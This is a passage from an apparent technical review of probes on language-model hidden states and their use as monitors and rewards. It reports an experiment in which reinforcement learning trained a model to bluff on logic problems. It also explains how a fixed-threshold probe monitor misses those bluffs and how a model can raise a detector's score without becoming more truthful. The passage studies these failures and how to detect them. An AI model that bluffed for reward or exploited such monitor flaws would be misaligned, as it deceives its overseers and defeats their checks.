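Small transformers trained on simple English facts went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, which they had not trained. When a statement about which language someone speaks followed two false sentences, the probability of the correct language was about 4.6 times lower than when it followed two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the means for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the probability again. This is evidence that the model uses something along the direction, although Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect a large model to use exactly the same mechanism as the small one.

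In this account, truth means agreement with what the training texts usually state about a subject. If most of them contain the same mistake, the truth direction would classify the mistake as true. The account also explains how a model can encode that a statement is false and still produce more falsehoods, since the encoding helps it predict what usually follows a false statement. The model can use the truth direction this way without checking its own answers.

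### Models trained to bluff

Reinforcement learning can change a model's answers so much that they no longer reflect what it has worked out. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (November 2026) deliberately produced this effect using logic problems. Each problem gives the model facts, rules and a goal, and the model has to say whether the goal can be derived. It can support DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that follows from the facts and rules, and a program checks the proof or list.

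The reward also paid a fixed amount *b* for DERIVABLE without a valid proof. On an underivable problem, this answer is a bluff that always pays. The honest answer pays *r*, but only if the list is correct. If the model's lists are correct with probability *p*, bluffing pays more on average when

*b* > *pr*

The starting model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, produced correct lists 77% of the time. With *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.9, the average reward would be 0.77 for an honest attempt and 0.9 for a bluff. In many of the runs where bluffing had the higher average reward, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of underivable problems by the end of training.

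Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to separate derivable from underivable problems. They later applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing and now claimed that nearly every problem could be solved. The probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so the models' hidden states still separated the two kinds of problem.

However, the scores of underivable problems had moved so far that the probe, at its original cut-off, classified 55–98% of them as derivable, matching the model's false answers. In the models that stayed honest or recovered, the same probe and cut-off were 91–99.6% accurate. A developer who monitored training with a fixed cut-off would therefore have missed most of the bluffs, despite the high AUROC. Resetting the cut-off requires new labelled examples or a good estimate of how many problems are underivable.

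This resembles the case of the model that always answered YES, where the ranking held but the threshold was wrong. Before the reinforcement learning, the model almost always gave the honest verdict, so the probe could have learned which verdict the model was inclined to give instead of whether the goal was derivable. That inclination could still vary between problems even after the model began answering DERIVABLE to nearly all of them. Comparing the probe with the logit margin between the two verdicts would show whether the hidden states contain more than this inclination.

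The result also doesn't show whether the bluffing models use the signal. The probe's scores and the model's answers moved in the same direction during training, but another change could have caused both. Steering the collapsed models back along the probe's direction would test this. If they then gave the honest verdict on underivable problems but not on derivable ones, the signal would be more than something left over from what the model computed before it was trained to bluff.

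## Using the score to choose answers and train models

A head can improve a model's answers even if the model doesn't use the information the head detects. The simplest way is to generate several answers, score them and keep the one with the highest score. A developer can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Scoring is harder during training, because the answers change as the model learns.

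### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling draws *N* answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. The head only has to rank answers to the same question, so a high AUROC pooled across questions does not guarantee that the head will help.

SWIFT, the linear head from *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, serves this purpose. At each token *t*, it computes a reward *r*ₜ from the hidden states of all layers, and a sigmoid function turns its second output into a weight *g*ₜ between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the weighted average

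*R* = (sum of *g*ₜ*r*ₜ) / (sum of *g*ₜ)

Suppose an answer has three tokens with rewards of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its score is 0.2 − 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5, whereas a plain average would give 1.33.

For each task, SWIFT learned from 6,000 questions with eight sampled answers each, labelled right or wrong. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the best result among seven reward models with about 7 to 13 billion weights.

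| Questions | One answer | SWIFT, best of 4 | SWIFT, best of 64 | Best rival, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2% | 55.4% | 62.6% | 53.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.4% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 53.6% | 69.6% | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| Code comprehension | 47.6% | 74.0% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.2% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 78.6% |

SWIFT clearly beats the rivals on three of the five tasks, with less than 0.005% as many weights. Its training on the same kind of question doesn't fully explain its lead, since one rival that was trained further on SWIFT's data still reached only 50.2% on MATH.

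More than half of SWIFT's gain on MATH doesn't require hidden states, however. The score rose from 47.2% to 62.6% with the full method, and to 55.8% with a version that used only the model's logits. The main comparison also leaves out choosing the most common answer, which needs no training and performed nearly as well on trivia as Orgad and colleagues' head.

SWIFT may partly detect whether a solution was finished. It gives especially high or low values to tokens such as "answer", "boxed" (part of the command that marks the final answer) and the end-of-turn marker. Generation stopped at 1,024 tokens, so a solution cut off at that limit would usually count as wrong. Detecting unfinished solutions is useful for choosing an answer, but it is not evidence that the model knows which of two finished solutions is right.

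Scoring an answer with SWIFT takes orders of magnitude less time and computation than with the larger reward models, because the backbone has already computed the hidden states while generating the answer. Using only four of Llama's layers barely changed the average accuracy on the three mathematical tasks. *HSRM* (2026) also shortens the input, by taking hidden states only at the ends of reasoning steps, which it finds from punctuation and line breaks. Neither method reduces the computation needed to generate 64 answers instead of one. SWIFT also needs separate training for each backbone.

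### Training a model to correct itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. They sampled answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 65 checkable claims per answer and checked each one twice using web search. It found no support for 23% of them. The hidden states came from Gemma, but the information about which claims were true came from Gemini and the web.

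The method has four steps:

1. **Locate the claims.** A small Transformer takes Gemma's hidden states and predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it.
2. **Classify them.** A second probe estimates the probability that each claim is false. Its AUROC on validation data was 0.94. The system flags claims with a probability of at least 0.7.
3. **Offer a way out.** In a separate context, Gemma sees the flagged claim and has to maintain, retract or correct it, with a short passage that could follow the claim in the answer.
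4. **Reward the response.** One probe estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error, and another the probability that a retraction withdrew the right part of the claim.

These probes all use attention, which lets them learn which tokens in a passage matter most, and none of them is linear. The claim classifier alone has millions of weights. The probes' success is therefore weaker evidence about what Gemma already encodes than a linear probe's success would be.

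For each flagged claim, the model being trained writes 32 responses. The frozen original Gemma processes each response, and the probes use its hidden states instead of those of the model being trained. The frozen Gemma also judges whether each response is readable and specific. Unreadable responses get a reward of −0.2, and vague ones get 0. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

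Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. When Prasad and colleagues collected their training data, 69% of Gemma's retractions of false claims were sound, but only 15% of its corrections worked. They therefore capped the reward for retractions at 0.65, below the 0.95 available for corrections, and subtracted a penalty *λ* that they updated during training:

new *λ* = old *λ* + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

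The penalty grows when retractions exceed 40% of the valid responses. Even so, after 60 of the 360 training steps, the model correctly retracted about half of the false claims the system had flagged but corrected fewer than 3% of them. By the end of training, it corrected 13% to 20%, depending on the random seed.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system reduced false claims by 58%. This reduction combines three effects, and we can use their results to express each in false claims per answer, averaged over three random seeds.

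| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections and retractions placed in its text | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting errors that these passages resolved | 7.4 | 13% |

So the model itself became only 10% less likely to make false claims. The largest effect came from inserting each correction or retraction into the answer before the model continued. The model then made fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64, but this explains little of the effect, because the share of its claims that were false also fell, from about 28% to 16%. Corrections earlier in an answer seem to make the model's later claims more accurate.

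Training accounts for only part of this effect. The original Gemma already made about 31% fewer false claims when the same probes flagged its claims and its own responses were placed in the text. Choosing the best of 32 responses also mattered little, since the trained system achieved a reduction of about 57% with just one.

Prasad and colleagues' final 13 points are a net figure, the errors resolved minus the true claims that the model abandoned after the system wrongly flagged them. The probes caught 56% of the false claims in these answers. Of the ones it was shown, the model correctly fixed 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. Gemma stood by 29% to 44% of wrongly flagged true claims before training and almost none afterwards.

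This change happened because the model earned nothing for maintaining a claim, even a true one, and so learned to give up whatever the system flagged. About 85% of the flags were right, so the model wrongly withdrew or altered roughly one true claim per answer.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on graded answers, without a probe, and showed how strongly the reward for each option affects behaviour. If a right answer gets 1 and everything else gets −1, a guess with probability *p* of being right gets 2*p* − 1 on average, which is never worse than the −1 for admitting ignorance. If admitting ignorance gets 0 instead, guessing is better only when *p* is above one half. On CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, the model trained with the first reward gave 60.3% right answers and 39.5% wrong ones. With the second, it gave 56.6% right and 19.4%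 wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Before training, 43.5% of its answers were wrong.

### Do the probes add anything?

Two comparisons suggest that the probes in *Features as Rewards* were useful. In the first, the original Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim. Using the probes to choose among them raised the resolution rate for caught errors from 17% to 34%, while using Gemma's own ratings on a ten-point scale raised it only to 22%. The second is an earlier attempt to train Gemma on its own ratings, which made it hallucinate more. However, only the probes had learned from Gemini's labels, and a rating in words is a weaker baseline than the model's token probabilities.

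The second comparison used the same labelled responses to fine-tune Gemma directly. With the flagging system in place, false claims fell by 39%, compared with 58% after reinforcement learning. Without the system, the fine-tuned model made as many false claims as before. The fine-tuning results come from only one random seed.

The probes also saved money. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064. Those figures exclude the cost of labelling about five million claims and 660,000 responses, which would be roughly $60,000 at the same price per search. Including it reduces the saving for a single run from about ninetyfold to about fivefold, though later runs could reuse the probes.

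Gemini graded the final results as well as the training data, so its consistent mistakes would count as successes. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking over 500 examples by hand. They also found that about 3% of answers with inserted passages became incoherent. In one, while describing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model wrongly retracted its claim to know of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said.

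### Cheap probes as judges

Xie and colleagues tested a simpler kind of reward with their linear probes, which predict whether an answer meets a written criterion. They fitted each probe on 500 answers, which cost about $2.43 to label with GPT-4o. They then used the probes to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, on 1,600 science questions. The reward was a weighted average of the predicted probabilities that an answer met each criterion. GPT-4o scored the trained models on 100 other questions.

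The table compares these scores with how well each judge agreed with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers. Agreement is measured in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria the answers met and criteria they missed. A macro-F1 of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement on fixed answers | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.232 |
| Probe on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
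| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B's written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

A linear probe on a small frozen model can supply a useful reward. Training with the 1.7B probe nearly tripled the model's score from GPT-4o, and judging with the 8B model's written verdicts took 10.7 times as long as judging with the probe. In a blind comparison, a member of the research team also preferred the probe-trained model's answer in 72 of 100 cases and the original's in six. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

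The most accurate probe on the fixed answers produced the worst trained model. This finding is tentative because each judge was used to train only one model and the confidence intervals are wide (0.573 to 0.708 for the 1.7B probe and 0.432 to 0.575 for the 8B probe). The agreement figures also come from probes fitted on a larger set of answers than the probes used for training. But both probes gave overly high rewards in a small sample of answers from late in training. The 8B probe's rewards averaged 1.000, although GPT-4o scored the resulting model at 0.506, and the 1.7B probe's rewards averaged 0.911, against a score of 0.643.

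### Why good ranking may not make a good reward

Choosing among answers uses only the order of their scores, while training also uses the gaps between the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, but can train a worse model than a less accurate reward model does.

The 8B probe left almost no gaps. All four answers to each sampled question scored above 0.95, with an average standard deviation of 0.0005 among them. Xie and colleagues used GRPO, a training method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. In its standard form,

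advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

and answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 1.0000, 0.9998, 0.9996 and 0.9994 give exactly the same advantages. In this form, GRPO would push just as hard on differences of a few ten-thousandths, which may be noise, as on real differences in quality. Prasad and colleagues divide by the spread of a whole batch instead, so groups with nearly equal rewards have little influence.

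A more basic problem is that training shifts the model's answers away from those used to fit and test the head. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and one answer in 1,000 is a peculiar kind of wrong answer that the head scores at 1, while it scores all the others at 0.6. On a fixed dataset, this flaw would lower the AUROC by at most 0.002, but best-of-64 sampling would draw at least one such answer on about 6% of questions.

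Reinforcement learning can make the flaw much more common. Developers usually add a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the original model. The policy that maximizes the reward minus this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / *β*)

With *β* = 0.05, the extra reward of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the flawed answers by exp(8), or about 2,981. Their share rises from 0.1% to 75%, so a model can learn to score higher on the detector without becoming more truthful. Flawed answers would still make up only one in 1,000 answers in a fixed test set, so the head's measured AUROC would not change.

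A head can become less accurate when it scores answers from unfamiliar models, even before its scores are used for training. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families to their test set, the 1.7B probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741. Malik and colleagues found a similar problem when they used full reward models to train other models. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on their benchmark produced models of similar quality, but results dropped significantly when the reward model had a different base from the model being trained or had learned from different prompts. Matching the base model and prompts can therefore matter more than a few extra points on a benchmark.

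### What a frozen copy protects against

If a probe used the hidden states of the model being trained, the model could raise its reward by changing those states while still writing the same false text. Prasad and colleagues prevent this by scoring the text with the frozen original model. The same text then always gets the same score, so the model being trained can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

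That different text may still be false. Freezing the backbone doesn't remove phrasings that the probe wrongly scores highly or correct errors in Gemini's labels. The readability and specificity checks and the penalty for moving away from a reference model rule out some ways of exploiting the probe. But Prasad and colleagues replace the reference with the current model every 192 steps, so the penalty slows the model's drift but doesn't keep it close to the original for the whole run.

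In their experiment, the safeguards seem to have been enough. Gemini found fewer false claims after training, so the model had not merely learned to raise the probes' scores. The probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. Using those states to choose the best of 32 responses resolved 55% of the caught errors, the same as using the frozen copy's states. The share of false claims that the system caught fell only from 62% to 61% during training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer optimization might produce a different result.

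The frozen copy should therefore be only one part of the protection. During training, the developer should regularly have an outside grader grade new answers from the current model and compare those grades with the head's scores. This check would have exposed the problem with the 8B probe, whose rewards had reached their maximum while GPT-4o gave the model it trained only about half marks.
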